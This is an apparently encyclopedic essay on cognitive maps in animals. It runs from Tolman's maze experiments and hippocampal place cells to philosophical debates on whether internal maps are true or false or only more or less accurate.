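# Can internal maps be true or false? Cognitive maps, accuracy and belief in animals and machines

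## Cognitive maps and what it means for one to be right or wrong

A cognitive map is an internal state that encodes the layout of an environment and that an animal or a machine uses to navigate it. Psychologists and neuroscientists have appealed to such maps since the 1940s to explain how rats, bees and people get around. Much philosophical work on representation concerns states that a sentence can express, such as the belief that it is raining. Cognitive maps also interest philosophers because a map in a rat's head might represent the world without sentences.

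A rat has eaten at the end of a certain passage every evening for a week. Tonight the experimenter has removed the food, but the rat still runs straight there. Most people watching would say it had made a mistake, but its behaviour doesn't show what the mistake is, because it fits three explanations. The rat may have only a habit of running that way when hungry. The habit failed to get it food this time, but a habit is neither correct nor incorrect. Alternatively, the rat's brain may hold a map that places food at the end of the passage. That map is now out of date, and is wrong in roughly the way a street plan is wrong when it shows a demolished bridge. Or the rat may have stored a record that food used to be there, in which case the record is right and the mistake lies in what the rat went on to expect.

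### Tolman's rats

Edward Tolman, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the term "cognitive map" to psychology in "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men", a 1948 paper reviewing maze experiments by him and his students. In a typical experiment, a hungry rat ran a maze once a day until it went from the entrance to the food without entering a blind alley. Tolman's opponents held that the rat learned this because reward strengthened individual connections between stimuli and responses. Tolman said they pictured the brain as a telephone switchboard, and he compared it instead to a map control room. *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* (Delmore, 2025) argues that he meant this comparison as a metaphor, not as a claim about representations inside the animal.

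Tolman based one of his arguments on latent learning, which is learning that does not show in behaviour until the animal has a use for it. Hugh Blodgett, working at Berkeley in the 1920s, ran three groups of hungry rats through a six-unit maze, one trial a day. The control group found food at the end from the start, and its errors fell steadily. A second group found no food in the maze for the first six days and ate only later, in the home cage. A third group found no food in the maze for the first two days. Until food appeared, the rats in both of these groups kept entering blind alleys and seemed to learn little. Once they had found food at the end, their errors dropped sharply within a day or so, much faster than the control group's. Tolman and Charles Honzik then saw the same sudden drop in a fourteen-unit maze, with rats that first found food on the eleventh day.

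The rats had evidently been learning all along, even without a reward. Tolman concluded that they had been building a map and used it once they had a reason to. *Memory Structure and Cognitive Maps* (2022), a survey of how psychologists and neuroscientists use the idea, lists this latent learning, along with shortcuts, as his grounds for crediting rats with maps. But latent learning alone does not show that what the rats learned had the form of a map. A rat that had learned only which turns lead nowhere, and not how the alleys are arranged, would improve just as suddenly.

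The shortcut experiment provides more direct evidence about form. In *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) trained 56 female rats on a roundabout route. Each rat crossed a circular table three feet wide, entered a walled alley on the far side, turned left, then right, then right again, and ran down a five-foot path to a box of wet food. The only light in the room came from a desk lamp with a 5-watt bulb, six inches behind the food box. By the end of the fourth day, each rat had made the full run five times.

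On the fifth day the experimenters took away the food box and the later stretches of the route, blocked the alley, and fixed new paths around the table at intervals of ten degrees. The paths looked like the rays of a sun, so the maze is usually called the sunburst maze. Path 6 ended four inches from where the entrance to the food box had been. The rats tried the blocked alley, came back, and explored the table and the first foot or so of several paths. They took three and a half minutes on average to choose a path, and three rats never chose one. Of the other 53, 19 rats (36 per cent) ran to the end of path 6. Nine rats (17 per cent) chose the next most popular, path 1, which was the outermost on the side where the food had been. The experimenters counted twelve paths, so chance would give each about 8 per cent. A total of 9 per cent chose the two paths nearest the old alley, which a rat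 would favour if it had merely learned to set off in a certain direction.

Like the rat in the passage, these nineteen rats ran to a spot where there was no longer any food. Tolman and his colleagues described them as expecting food there. By their definition, a rat expects food at a location if, when it is hungry and finds its practised path blocked, it takes the path that points directly to that location. They compared the rat to a person who reads and believes a sign with the words "There is bread in the kitchen". Such a person has no fixed response to the sign, and can set off for the kitchen from a room they have never started from before. That person is wrong if there is no bread in the kitchen, which suggests that the rat might be wrong too. But the definition only gives the conditions under which a rat counts as expecting food, and leaves open whether anything inside the rat is itself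 true or false.

Another well-known weakness of the experiment is that the lamp stood right behind the food in both training and the test, so the rats may simply have run towards the light. Tolman and colleagues anticipated this objection. They pointed out that the rats had faced the lamp head-on during training, whereas on path 6 its light reached them at an angle of 50 degrees. They also argued that rats drawn by the light should have spread over the neighbouring paths 5 and 7, where the angles were 40 and 60 degrees, but only five rats chose either. In their view, the rats used the lamp as a landmark to work out where the food had been.

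Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, tested this objection with 60 people in a virtual copy of the maze. Those who trained and chose without a lamp showed no preference for the direct path, while those who had the lamp above the goal throughout were more likely to head the right way. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, gathered 47 rat experiments from 13 published studies, including the original, and found a preference for the shortcut in only 17 per cent of them. The rats rarely headed for the light either, and often picked a path next to the one they had practised. Because the original experimenters never moved the lamp away from the food, we can't rule out that their rats were following it. The sunburst maze therefore shows what using a map would look like, but it is poor evidence that rats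 use one. Duvelle and Grieves stress that the wider theory rests on much other evidence.

### A map in the hippocampus

In 1978 John O'Keefe, of University College London, and Lynn Nadel, then at Dalhousie University, published *The Hippocampus as a Cognitive Map*. The hippocampus is a curved structure deep in the brain that is important for memory. O'Keefe and Nadel gave little weight to the sunburst result because the lamp made "a strong place-learning interpretation of these data impossible" (quoted in Duvelle and Grieves). They took the word "map" far more literally than Tolman had. O'Keefe and Nadel (1979) described the map of an environment as a set of representations of places, connected in a way that represents the distances and directions between them. An animal builds the map by exploring. It can then use the map to locate itself and things such as food and danger, and to get from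 one place to another by any available route.

They contrasted the map with two simpler ways of navigating: approaching or avoiding a particular cue, and making a particular movement at a particular point. In a T-shaped maze with food always in the right-hand arm, a rat might reach the food by going to that place in the room, heading for a cue behind the arm, or turning right at the junction, and an observer could not tell which. If the experimenter moves the starting arm to the opposite side, a rat that has learned to turn right ends up in the wrong arm, but one that has learned the place does not. The experimenter needs another test to tell whether the rat has learned the place or a cue, such as swapping the two goal arms to see whether it follows something in the arm itself.

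If the proposal is right, rats without a working hippocampus should lose the map and keep the simpler strategies, and O'Keefe and Nadel found that pattern in the studies they reviewed. Damaged rats were almost always worse than healthy rats at complex mazes, but they did better at one kind of task, in which an animal had to escape shocks by shuttling back and forth between two compartments. The animal had to keep returning to where it had recently been in danger, and healthy rats hesitated to go back. O'Keefe and Nadel's explanation was that the healthy rats had recorded the place as dangerous, which it had been, and the damaged rats had not. If that is right, an animal with a record of what happened where can do worse at a task than an animal without one.

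Much of the evidence for the theory comes from recordings of single neurons. A place cell is a neuron in the hippocampus that fires mainly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings, called the cell's place field. O'Keefe and his student Jonathan Dostrovsky reported the first place cells in 1971. According to The Psychologist, they recorded from 76 positions in the brains of 23 rats, and at eight of those positions activity reached its full strength only when the rat was in a particular part of a small platform. The firing does not depend on which way the animal faces or on any single landmark. Researchers can use the activity of a whole population of place cells to work out where the animal is to within a few centimetres, according to *spatial research*, a University of York page.

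Grid cells, first described in 2005, lie in the medial entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the hippocampus's input. Each one fires when the animal is at any of many evenly spaced points that form a triangular grid across the floor. Many neuroscientists suspect that this regular spacing gives the map its measure of distance.

A head-direction cell fires when the animal's head points in one particular direction, wherever the animal is. Together these cells act as a compass set by the surroundings rather than by magnetic north. Duvelle and Grieves review the only study that has recorded these cells in a sunburst maze. The cells' preferred directions moved by less than one degree on average between training and test, but the rats made an average of 5.5 wrong choices. Evidently, a rat can choose the wrong path even when its head-direction cells keep the same preferred directions.

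Path integration means keeping track of one's position by adding up the distance and direction of one's own movements. It works in the dark because the animal doesn't need to see its surroundings, but its errors build up. An animal whose sense of direction is off by ten degrees will misjudge its position by almost 90 centimetres after a straight run of five metres, and it can correct the error only by using a familiar wall or landmark. Path integration can also produce a shortcut without a map of the surroundings, because an animal that has added up its outward movements already has the direct line to the goal. But it explains Tolman's result poorly, because small errors in the sum should have led rats to take the paths on either side of path 6, which they seldom chose.

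### Content, vehicle and correctness

Asking whether a map is right or wrong requires separating its vehicle, the physical state that carries a content, from the content itself, which is how the map shows things to be. The vehicle of a paper map of a town is ink on paper, and its content includes the station lying north of the river. In a rat, the vehicle would be something like a pattern of activity in the hippocampus, or the connections that make that pattern possible, and the content might be that there is food at the end of the passage. The pattern of activity can be strong or weak and can last half a second, but these physical properties don't make it wrong about the food.

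A representation's correctness condition is how the world must be for the representation to be right. On the reading just given, the condition for the rat's map is that there is food at the end of the passage. A correctness condition can be either a truth-condition or an accuracy condition. Sentences have truth-conditions, and so do propositions, which are what sentences express and what people believe or deny. Truth-conditions are all-or-nothing, so "the station is north of the river" is either true or not. Pictures and scale models seem to have accuracy conditions instead, which they usually meet to some degree. A plan that puts the station ten metres out of place is better than one that puts it a kilometre out, and it would be odd to insist that both are simply false. Much of the dispute is about which kind of condition a cognitive map has, if it has either.

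Misrepresenting means having content that does not match the world, which is different from breaking down. A street plan whose ink has run in the rain can't show the station in the wrong place, because it no longer shows the station at all. Similarly, on O'Keefe and Nadel's theory, rats with a damaged hippocampus do poorly in mazes because they have lost the map, not because they have a false one. The rat in the empty corner has a working hippocampus. If it misrepresents anything, it does so because the mechanism did its job and the world has since changed.

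A theory of content therefore has to explain how a state can be about food at a place where there is no food. It also has to explain why the content is that food is there now, and not that food was there last week, because whether the rat is wrong depends on which content the state has. O'Keefe and Nadel describe a group of hippocampal neurons, which they called misplace units, that fired most vigorously when a rat sniffed at a spot where something familiar was missing or something new had appeared. They proposed that these cells detect a mismatch between what the rat senses at a place and what its map would lead it to expect, and that they trigger exploration that updates the map. This suggests that something in the rat can be corrected, but it does not settle what the map represents. The cells compare one internal signal with another, and someone who doubts that either signal has content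 can describe the process as a mismatch between two patterns of activity.

### Errors of layout and errors of position

A map in use has a layout, which is a lasting record of what is where, and a position estimate, which marks where the user is now. In a shopping centre directory, the floor plan is the layout and the "you are here" sticker is the position estimate. On O'Keefe and Nadel's account, the connections among the brain's representations of places make up the layout, and the place cells firing at the moment mark the position.

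Either part can be wrong while the other is right. The rat in the empty corner knows where it is, but its layout is out of date. Suppose the food is still in its usual place, but someone carries the rat in the dark to a different passage of the same shape. The rat runs to the end and finds no food. Its layout is correct, but it is wrong about where it is.

An error in the map's layout and an error in the rat's estimate of its own position can look identical from outside. Let *p* be the rat's position and *p′* its estimate of that position. Let *g* be the food's position and *g′* the food's position on the rat's map. If its sense of direction is sound, the rat makes the movement that would take it from *p′* to *g′*, but starts from *p*. It therefore misses the food by (*g′* − *g*) − (*p′* − *p*), the error in the layout minus the error in the rat's estimate of its own position. The two errors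 can cancel out. Suppose the food in a straight corridor is three metres from the west wall, but the rat's map puts it at four metres. The rat is one metre from the wall but estimates that it is two metres away. It runs two metres east and reaches the food despite both errors.

A successful run therefore does not prove that a map is correct, and a single failed run does not show which part is wrong. Comparing several runs to different goals can identify the faulty part. If the layout has one feeding site in the wrong place, the rat will go astray whenever it heads for that site, wherever it starts, but will find the other sites without trouble. If the rat's estimate of its own position is off, every run will miss by the same distance in the same direction until the rat uses a landmark to correct the estimate.

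All of this assumes that a state of a rat's brain can be wrong about where the food is or where the rat is. Philosophers disagree about whether it can, and in what sense. Some hold that cognitive maps have truth-conditions, so a map that places food in an empty corner is false in the same way as the sentence "there is food in the corner". Others reply that a map can be more or less accurate but never true, because it lacks predication, the way a sentence applies a property to a named thing. On a third view, correctness depends on how the animal uses the map. The animal succeeds by exploiting a correspondence between the relations among the map's parts and the relations among places, and the map is wrong when the correspondence the animal relies on fails to hold. Still others deny that internal maps have any content, or allow them content only as part of a description that a theorist finds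 useful.

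## The view that maps are true or false as sentences are

Philosophers who think that maps can be true or false often start from a remark by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. In *General Propositions and Causality*, written in 1929, he described a belief as "a map of neighbouring space by which we steer". Beliefs can be true or false, so if beliefs are maps, some maps can be true or false too.

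Ramsey did not apply the image to everything in the mind. He thought a general law, such as "all swans are white", is a rule for judging any swan we meet. He was also not talking about maps in rats. *The Next Swan*, an essay on his theory of knowledge, points out that he distinguished beliefs that people hold consciously and express in words or images from mere habits of response, such as an animal's avoidance of food it has learned is harmful.

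Later philosophers turned the image into a theory of how the mind represents. Armstrong (1973), in *Belief, Truth and Knowledge*, held that beliefs about particular facts are structures in the mind that map reality. An element of the map represents water, for example, because it comes from the believer's capacity to act selectively towards water. A general belief is a disposition to extend the map. Someone who believes that every river reaches the sea will add a mouth for each river they add to the map. He held that a belief is true if it corresponds to reality, but he did not require each belief to match exactly one fact.

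Several philosophers think that a belief can be true without being built like a sentence. Lewis, in *Reduction of Mind*, defined mental states by their typical causes and effects. That definition doesn't require beliefs to be made of sentences, and he offered Ramsey's map as an alternative. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson developed this alternative in *Philosophy of Mind and Cognition* (1996). They pointed out that we could cut a map into pieces in many different ways, and that no one set of pieces would be the basic one. A map therefore has no smallest part that is true or false, but they still thought a map could be true. Weatherson (2024), in *Belief*, wrote that to believe something is to steer by a map that represents it as true.

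### What a map rules out

Philosophers agree that a proposition determines a truth-condition, but on little else about what propositions are, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*. Lewis and Robert Stalnaker proposed that a proposition is a set of possible worlds, where a possible world is a complete way things could be. On this view, the proposition that it is raining in Leeds is the set of all worlds in which it is raining there, and the proposition is true if the actual world is one of them.

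This account does not mention words, so it applies to maps as easily as to sentences. If a field is divided into a three-by-three grid, and we care only about which squares contain a nest, which contain water and which contain food, there are 27 yes-or-no questions, and so 2²⁷, or about 134 million, ways the field could be. The sentence "there is water in the south-east square" is true in half of them.

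Suppose an animal has a map of the field with one marker for a nest, one for water and one for food. If the map represents only that each thing is where its marker is, it settles three of the questions and leaves about 17 million possibilities open. If it also represents that there is no nest, water or food anywhere else, it settles all 27 questions and leaves one possibility. Either way, the map fits some possibilities and not others, and it is true if the actual field is one of those it fits.

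The account also explains how maps and sentences can conflict. A driver who sees a bridge on a map and then reads a sign saying the bridge has gone can't accept both, because no possible world fits both. We can also combine information from the two. If someone tells you the shop nearest the station closes at six, you can look at a map and learn which shop closes at six. Camp, in *Why Maps are Not Propositional*, rejects the comparison between maps and sentences, but she accepts that a common propositional code would make it easier to combine information from different kinds of representation.

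Ordinary speech also gives this view some support. King (2024), in *The Contents of Maps*, found people online asking "Which do you believe, the map or the GPS?" and calling a map in the Mercator projection "a total lie". King treats believing or doubting a map as an attitude to its content. But this evidence is weak. People also talk of believing their own eyes, and may mean only that they trust their eyes as a source. Someone who calls the Mercator map a lie is presumably complaining that it makes countries far from the equator look too big, not that it puts them in the wrong place.

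### Markers as predicates, coordinates as names

Two formal theories go further than the possible-worlds account by deriving a map's truth-condition from its parts. Both treat a map as something like a set of simple sentences, each applying a predicate to a named place.

On Ian Pratt's theory, published in 1993, a symbol on a map has two components: a marker X and a pair of coordinates (*x*, *y*). One function, *I*, assigns to each marker the thing it stands for. Another, *μ*, assigns to each pair of coordinates a place in the world. The symbol is true if and only if *I*(X) is located at *μ*(*x*, *y*). In the map of the field, let the first coordinate count squares from the west and the second count them from the south. Its three symbols are ⟨nest, (1, 1)⟩, ⟨water, (3, 1)⟩ and ⟨food, (2, 3)⟩. The map is true if and only if:

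- there is a nest in the south-west square, water in the south-east square, and food in the middle square of the northern row; and
- no other square contains a nest, water or food.

Pratt calls the second condition minimality. He traces it to our general habit of assuming that things are normal unless someone has told us otherwise.

Suppose the food is really in the north-east square, one square east of its marker. The nest and water symbols are true but the food symbol is false, so the whole map is false. It also fails the second condition, because it doesn't mark the food in the north-east square. An animal using this map would find the water but miss the food, so the truth or falsity of each symbol is a better guide to how the animal will fare than the falsity of the whole map.

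It may seem harsh to call the map false when the food is one square from its marker, since an animal that got that close might well smell the food, and the map would be just as false if the food were in the opposite corner of the field. A defender of truth-conditions can reply that we treat sentences in the same way. Camp notes that it is often at least as natural to assess a book for accuracy as for truth. A guidebook with one wrong address is highly accurate, even though each of its sentences is simply true or false. But counting a map's true symbols does not measure how far off a marker is, because two of the map's three symbols are true whether the food is one square from its marker or two. To allow for near misses, the defender would have to let a marker stand for something looser, such as food within ten metres of a point.

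Roberto Casati and Achille Varzi set out the other theory in *Parts and Places* (1999). They treat the regions of a map as names and its colours as predicates. Suppose the map of the field has a brown square for the nest, a blue one for water and a yellow one for food. The regions of one colour together form what Casati and Varzi call an atomic map stage. The blue stage is true if and only if the place that the blue region stands for has water and the rest of the mapped area does not. The whole map is true if and only if all its stages are true. Casati and Varzi also require the regions of the map to fit together as the places do. For example, the region for France must lie inside the region for Europe and touch the region for Italy.

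Ben Blumson, a philosopher at the National University of Singapore, would drop clause (b). Blumson, in *Mental Maps*, argues that an unmarked square only suggests that there is no water there, because a cooperative mapmaker would have marked it. That explanation suits printed maps better than a map in an animal's brain, which has no mapmaker trying to be helpful. The choice makes a difference if the field has a second pool of water that the map does not mark:

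| The field | Pratt | Casati and Varzi | Blumson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly as the map shows | True | True | True |
| Food one square east of its marker | False, because the food symbol is false | False, because the yellow stage is false | False, because the yellow stage is false |
| A second, unmarked pool | False, although every symbol is true | False, because the blue stage is false | True |

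Blumson raised a different problem for Casati and Varzi in an earlier paper, *Maps and Meaning*. We learn names one at a time, but any change in the shape, size or position of a region makes a different region, so a map has infinitely many regions and nobody could learn separately what each one stands for. Someone who understood only the green and blue stages of a world map could understand just four maps: one with the green stage, one with the blue, one with both, and perhaps an empty one. A system of coordinates would solve the problem, but Blumson argues that it would replace their theory instead of completing it. Pratt's theory already uses coordinates, so it is less open to this objection.

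Both theories cover only simple maps. Casati and Varzi, for instance, leave out labels, distance and direction. Camp thinks both theories get the truth-conditions largely right for the maps they cover, but she disputes the claim that those maps have the structure of sentences.

### Blumson's argument that maps are built like language

According to the language of thought hypothesis, thinking takes place in a mental language whose words combine into sentences. Jerry Fodor, who revived the hypothesis in the 1970s, argued that it explains why thought is systematic and productive. Thought is systematic in the sense that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. It is also productive, meaning that there is no limit to the number of new thoughts a person could have.

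Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson replied that maps are systematic and productive too. Anyone who can understand a map on which Collingwood is east of Fitzroy can understand one on which Fitzroy is east of Collingwood, and people can understand any number of maps they have never seen. If so, mental maps would explain both features as well as mental sentences do. Blumson agrees that maps have these features, but argues that they have them for the same reasons language does, so map-like thought is no real alternative to language-like thought.

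He first considers ways of telling the two apart. Lewis suggested that a representation is language-like to the extent that its parts represent parts of what the whole represents. But maps pass that test, since the lower half of a world map represents the southern hemisphere. Fodor's test was whether the same part can occur in many different representations. Maps pass that too, since a map of Sydney can be part of a map of New South Wales, Australia or the world.

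Blumson then turns to recursion, in which a rule applies repeatedly to its own results. If you know who "Annette" refers to, and that "the father of" followed by a name or description of a person refers to that person's father, you can understand "the father of the father of Annette" and so on without limit. Contour lines work similarly. Suppose the smallest ring on a map stands for a height of 500 metres, and each ring around it stands for a height 20 metres lower than the ring inside it. A reader who knows this can work out the height of the tenth ring, or the hundredth.

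One objection is that such rules must start from smallest parts, which maps don't have. Blumson answers that the rules can start from medium-sized parts, such as a single contour line. He admits that the rules then don't explain what smaller parts represent, and that not all of a map's productivity comes from recursion. With a scale and two icons, a mapmaker can represent infinitely many distances by changing the space between the icons.

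Another objection is that any way of dividing a map is arbitrary. A plain green region could consist of a left half and a right half, or of a top half and a bottom half. Blumson replies that sentences raise the same problem, since we can divide "John loves Mary" into "John" and "loves Mary" or into "John loves" and "Mary". He borrows a solution from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences. A speaker might understand it using twenty rules, one for each word, or a hundred, one for each sentence. We could find out which by seeing what the speaker learns and forgets together. If forgetting one name makes ten sentences unintelligible at once, the speaker was using a rule for that name. Blumson thinks the right way to divide a map likewise depends on the abilities of the people who read it. This answer does not directly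 apply to a rat, which uses the map in its brain without reading it, but an experimenter might still ask which abilities the rat gains and loses together.

Blumson also argues that maps have logical structure. A map is true if and only if all its coloured stages are true, so it works like several statements joined by "and" and entails each of them. A blank map has no stage that could be false, so it is true however the world is, like the sentence "either it is raining or it isn't". But maps have no obvious equivalent of "not" or "or". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the negation of a map is not a map, so a theory on which all thought is map-like will struggle to explain complex beliefs, such as the belief that if one singer cancels, either another will perform or there will be no concert.

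Blumson replies that this is an accident of the maps we use, because other diagrams can express negation. In a system devised by the philosopher Charles Peirce, a ring drawn around a statement negates it, and two statements side by side mean that both are true. Combining these gives "or" and "if". But a ring in Peirce's system doesn't stand for a place, so the example doesn't show that a map can express negation, and Blumson's case is stronger for "and" than for logic in general.

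If he is right about even that much, finding a map in a rat's brain would show that some of the structure people associate with sentences does not need words, not that the rat represents the world without sentence-like structure.

### How a map represents what it does

The possible-worlds account is weak because it is so general. An aerial photograph of the field also rules out many ways the field could be, so it has a truth-condition too. Camp observes that we could describe the photograph in an extremely long sentence that gave the colour of every point. If a representation is propositional whenever it rules out some possibilities and not others, then every informative picture is propositional, and it is trivial that maps are too.

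The account specifies what a map represents but not how. The drawn map of the field and a list of coordinates for the nest, the water and the food fit exactly the same set of possible worlds if we interpret them in the same way, so the account does not distinguish between them. But someone with the map can measure the distance from the water to the food, whereas someone with only the list has to calculate it as the square root of 1² + 2², or about 2.2 squares. Two animals that stored the same information in these two ways might find different tasks easy and make different mistakes.

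The account also doesn't explain why a pattern of brain activity fits some possibilities and not others. A printed map has a key and a scale that show what its markers and coordinates stand for. Pratt's functions *I* and *μ* specify this in his theory, but he has to assume them. For maps in the head, one attempt at an explanation is Armstrong's suggestion that a marker represents water because of how the believer acts towards water.

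These weaknesses matter less if the question is only whether maps have truth-conditions. If the map in a rat's brain represents that there is food at the end of a passage, and there is none, the possible-worlds account counts the map as false, however the brain stores it. The further claim that maps are true in the way sentences are requires a theory like Pratt's or Casati and Varzi's. Pratt, Casati and Varzi, and Blumson all make the stronger claim that a marker applies a property to a place as a predicate does. Camp and the philosopher Michael Rescorla deny this. Fitts considers another possibility, that if propositions get their power to represent from mental processes, a mind that used maps might produce propositions of a different kind.

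## The view that maps are accurate but not true

Someone can think that the rat's map is wrong about the food without thinking that it is false. The philosopher Tyler Burge distinguishes truth from accuracy. Propositions that match the world are true, while other representations that match it, such as perceptions and pictures, are accurate. If cognitive maps are not propositions, they can be accurate or inaccurate, but not true or false.

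Burge developed this idea mainly for perception, in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks a perception has one element that picks out a particular thing and another that attributes a kind, property or relation to it. When a rat sees a pellet, its perception picks out the pellet and might attribute a certain size to it. If the pellet is bigger than that, the perception is inaccurate. The two elements resemble the subject and predicate of a sentence, but Burge denies that the attributing element is a concept, because it works only as part of perceiving something. Someone with the concept of a cat, by contrast, can think that cats are mammals when no cat is in sight.

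Whether accuracy differs from truth depends on what a proposition is. On the possible-worlds account, the content of every informative map is a proposition, and accuracy is the same as truth. Anyone who wants to distinguish them has to find a difference either in how accuracy works or in how maps are built.

### Degrees of accuracy

According to Camp, the philosopher Tim Crane argued in 2009 that truth is absolute but accuracy comes in degrees, and that pictures can be accurate but not true. One portrait of a woman can be more accurate than another, but if two sentences about her are true, neither is truer. Maps seem to be like portraits in this respect.

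Camp agrees that there is a difference, but doesn't think it stops maps from being true. She points out that people judge maps to be true or false, and do so more naturally than they judge pictures that way. Judgements of truth also often depend on people's interests. A driver may accept "the road is straight" as true when a surveyor would not.

Two maps can both be strictly false but differ in their degree of accuracy. Suppose the map of the field, with its markers for a nest, water and food, now gives positions in metres. In one version the food marker is 5 metres from the food, and in another it is 50 metres away. The other two markers are exactly right in both. We can measure how wrong each version is by its root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared distance between each marker and the thing it stands for.

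- Food marker 5 metres out: √((0² + 0² + 5²)/3) ≈ 2.9 metres
- Food marker 50 metres out: √((0² + 0² + 50²)/3) ≈ 28.9 metres

An animal that can smell food from 10 metres away would find it with the first map and miss it with the second, so the size of the error matters even though both maps are false.

But if we set a tolerance, we get a truth-condition. Suppose a map counts as true if its error is no more than 10 metres. The first map is then true and the second false, and every map either meets the condition or doesn't. If we did this for every tolerance, a map's error would be the smallest tolerance at which it was true. A scale of accuracy therefore contains the same information as a series of truth-conditions, each looser than the last. Sentences can be more or less wrong too. If the food is 41 metres from the nest, "the food is 40 metres from the nest" is false, but it is much closer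 to the truth than "the food is 90 metres from the nest". So degrees of accuracy don't show that maps lack truth-conditions, only that a single truth-condition leaves out how wrong a map is.

Someone also has to choose how to measure the error. A map with all three markers out by 2.9 metres has the same root-mean-square error as a map with one marker out by 5 metres. But an animal that can detect things from 4 metres away would find everything with the first map and miss something with the second. If all three markers are 5 metres too far east, the error is 5 metres, but the distances and directions between the markers are correct, so an animal that had reached the nest could still use the map to get to the water.

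The tolerance is harder to justify for a rat's map than for a printed one. People who use printed maps can say how much precision they need, but a rat can't. If we set the tolerance by how close the rat has to get before it can smell the food, the same map could be right when the food is cheese and wrong when it is dry pellets, or become wrong because the rat had a blocked nose. If a scientist chose a tolerance to suit the experiment, whether the rat's map is right would depend partly on the scientist.

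### The argument from absence

Michael Rescorla bases his case on how maps are built. If a map uses a marker for mountains, we usually assume that places without the marker have no mountains. In logic, by contrast, the sentence "F(a)" means that the thing named *a* has the property F, and it implies nothing about whether anything else has it. On the logician Gottlob Frege's analysis of predication, a predicate is like a function that takes only the named thing as input and gives "true" or "false" as output.

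Casati and Varzi's theory does not fit this analysis. The theory requires every place not marked blue to have no water, so the truth of the blue part of a map depends on places to which the map doesn't apply the predicate. Rescorla concludes that putting a marker on a map is a different operation from applying a predicate to a name.

The philosopher Ben Bronner disputes the claim that a missing marker on a map represents an absence. He argues that we have no reason to think it ever does and, like Blumson, thinks the map merely suggests the absence. Futility Closet's *Maps and Symbols* (2022) quotes his examples. Suppose there are mountains on both sides of a river, but a map shows only those to the north. People tend to call this map inaccurate, although they wouldn't say the same of the sentence "there are mountains north of the river". But if a map shows only some national capitals, people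 call it incomplete and don't take it to mean that the others don't exist.

Camp also doubts that the contrast is as sharp as Rescorla thinks. If you draw someone a map to a party and mark a petrol station just before an important turning, you don't mean that there are no other petrol stations on the route. She thinks the intuition that a map represents unmarked things as absent is very strong for published maps designed for general navigation, but much weaker for informal ones.

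The philosopher John Kulvicki accepts that missing markers represent absences but still thinks maps have predicates. In his view, markers come in families, and a place can have only one marker from each. Blue, green and beige might stand for water, land and beach. Having no marker from a family also counts as a predicate, which means that the place has none of those features. Each place gets its own predicate, and whether that predicate applies depends only on that place, so Rescorla's objection no longer works. Camp likes the idea of families but complains that Kulvicki doesn't explain why predicates are organised this way in maps but not in sentences.

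It is unclear how any of this applies to a map in a brain, which has no mapmaker. O'Keefe and Nadel's misplace units respond to new things as well as missing ones, which might suggest that the rat's map represents unmarked places as empty. But the cells would fire the same way if the map left open whether those places were empty and some other process led the rat to expect nothing there. The argument from absence is therefore a weak reason to deny that a rat's map is true or false.

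### Four marks of a proposition

Camp's own argument concerns how the parts of a representation combine. She compares several accounts of how propositions are put together, and finds that the combining operation has four features in all of them:

- It is digital, meaning that it takes a small number of separate items, usually one or two, such as a name and a predicate.
- It is universal, or nearly so. We can say almost anything of almost anything, even that Julius Caesar was a prime number.
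- It is asymmetrical, because the items have different roles. "Bob loves Mary" and "Mary loves Bob" have the same words but different meanings.
- It is recursive, so one sentence can contain another, which contains another, and so on.

She argues that maps largely lack these features. They are not universal, because putting a marker at a point on a map can only mean that something is at the corresponding place. A map can't represent that someone in a red shirt is carrying a gun without putting that person somewhere. Camp compares this with a family tree, in which a shared branching point means a shared ancestor. It is simpler to say that the way a family tree's parts combine already has a meaning, which limits what the tree can represent, than to insist that it has the structure of sentences and people happen to use it for only one subject. Maps are limited in the same way, because they use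 spatial relations to represent spatial relations.

Camp also finds little asymmetry or recursion in maps. If a map has markers for Steve, a red shirt and a gun at the same point, all three are there, and the order of the markers makes no difference. Some maps do contain layers of information. A cartographer might use hue for the most common disease in each region, the strength of the colour for how common it is, and texture for how reliable the figures are. The texture then qualifies the figure for frequency, not the other way round. Camp replies that this order comes from what the markers stand for, not from how the map combines them. She admits that she may just lack the imagination to find a counterexample. Blumson's contour lines may be one, since the height of each ring depends on the height of the ring inside it, though they allow only one kind of nesting.

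Camp argues that maps are not digital either, because each marker is related to all the others. If we move the water marker, we change its distance or direction from everything else. A map with 20 markers represents 190 distances, one for each pair, and moving one marker can change 19 of them. Someone who had written all 190 as sentences would have to correct those 19 one at a time, and if they missed some, the sentences would contradict one another in a way that nobody could draw on a map. Camp concludes that a map is not a set of statements joined by "and", because we can change one statement in such a set without changing the rest.

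This argument works better against a list of distances than against Pratt's theory, which treats a map as a list of markers with coordinates. That list contains no distances, so if we change the water's coordinates, every distance we then calculate will be correct. Only distances calculated and stored before the change would be out of date. Camp's remaining complaint is that on Pratt's theory we have to work out spatial relations, whereas a map represents them directly.

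She limits her argument to physical maps and leaves its consequences for the mind to later work. But she adds that a map in a computer or a brain need not copy the shape of the space it represents. It is enough that the map has the function of representing such a space, and that changing one of its elements automatically changes all the relations that depend on it. Experimenters could look for these automatic changes. If a rat discovers that a familiar landmark has moved and at once adjusts all its routes to and from the landmark, it probably has a map, whereas a rat that has to relearn the routes one by one probably has separate records.

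Two other sources support the view that cognitive maps and thoughts differ in structure. Rescorla, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the language of thought, notes that animals don't seem to navigate by deductive inference, so logical structure in their maps would serve no purpose. *Mapping content* (2025) argues that cognitive maps probably don't involve concepts, because the maps seem to be structured differently from beliefs and desires.

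### Content and target

Camp denies that maps have the structure of propositions, but she thinks they can be true. She suggests that a map is true if some region of the world contains the things its markers stand for, in the same spatial arrangement as the markers. This covers maps that are not tied to one place. For example, the head of a chain of chemist's shops could draw a plan showing where every shop should keep its toothbrushes, and the plan would be true of each shop that followed it.

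But this condition would make the map of the field true if any field anywhere had a nest, water and food in the right arrangement, even if this field did not. To say that the map is wrong about this field, we need something that connects the two.

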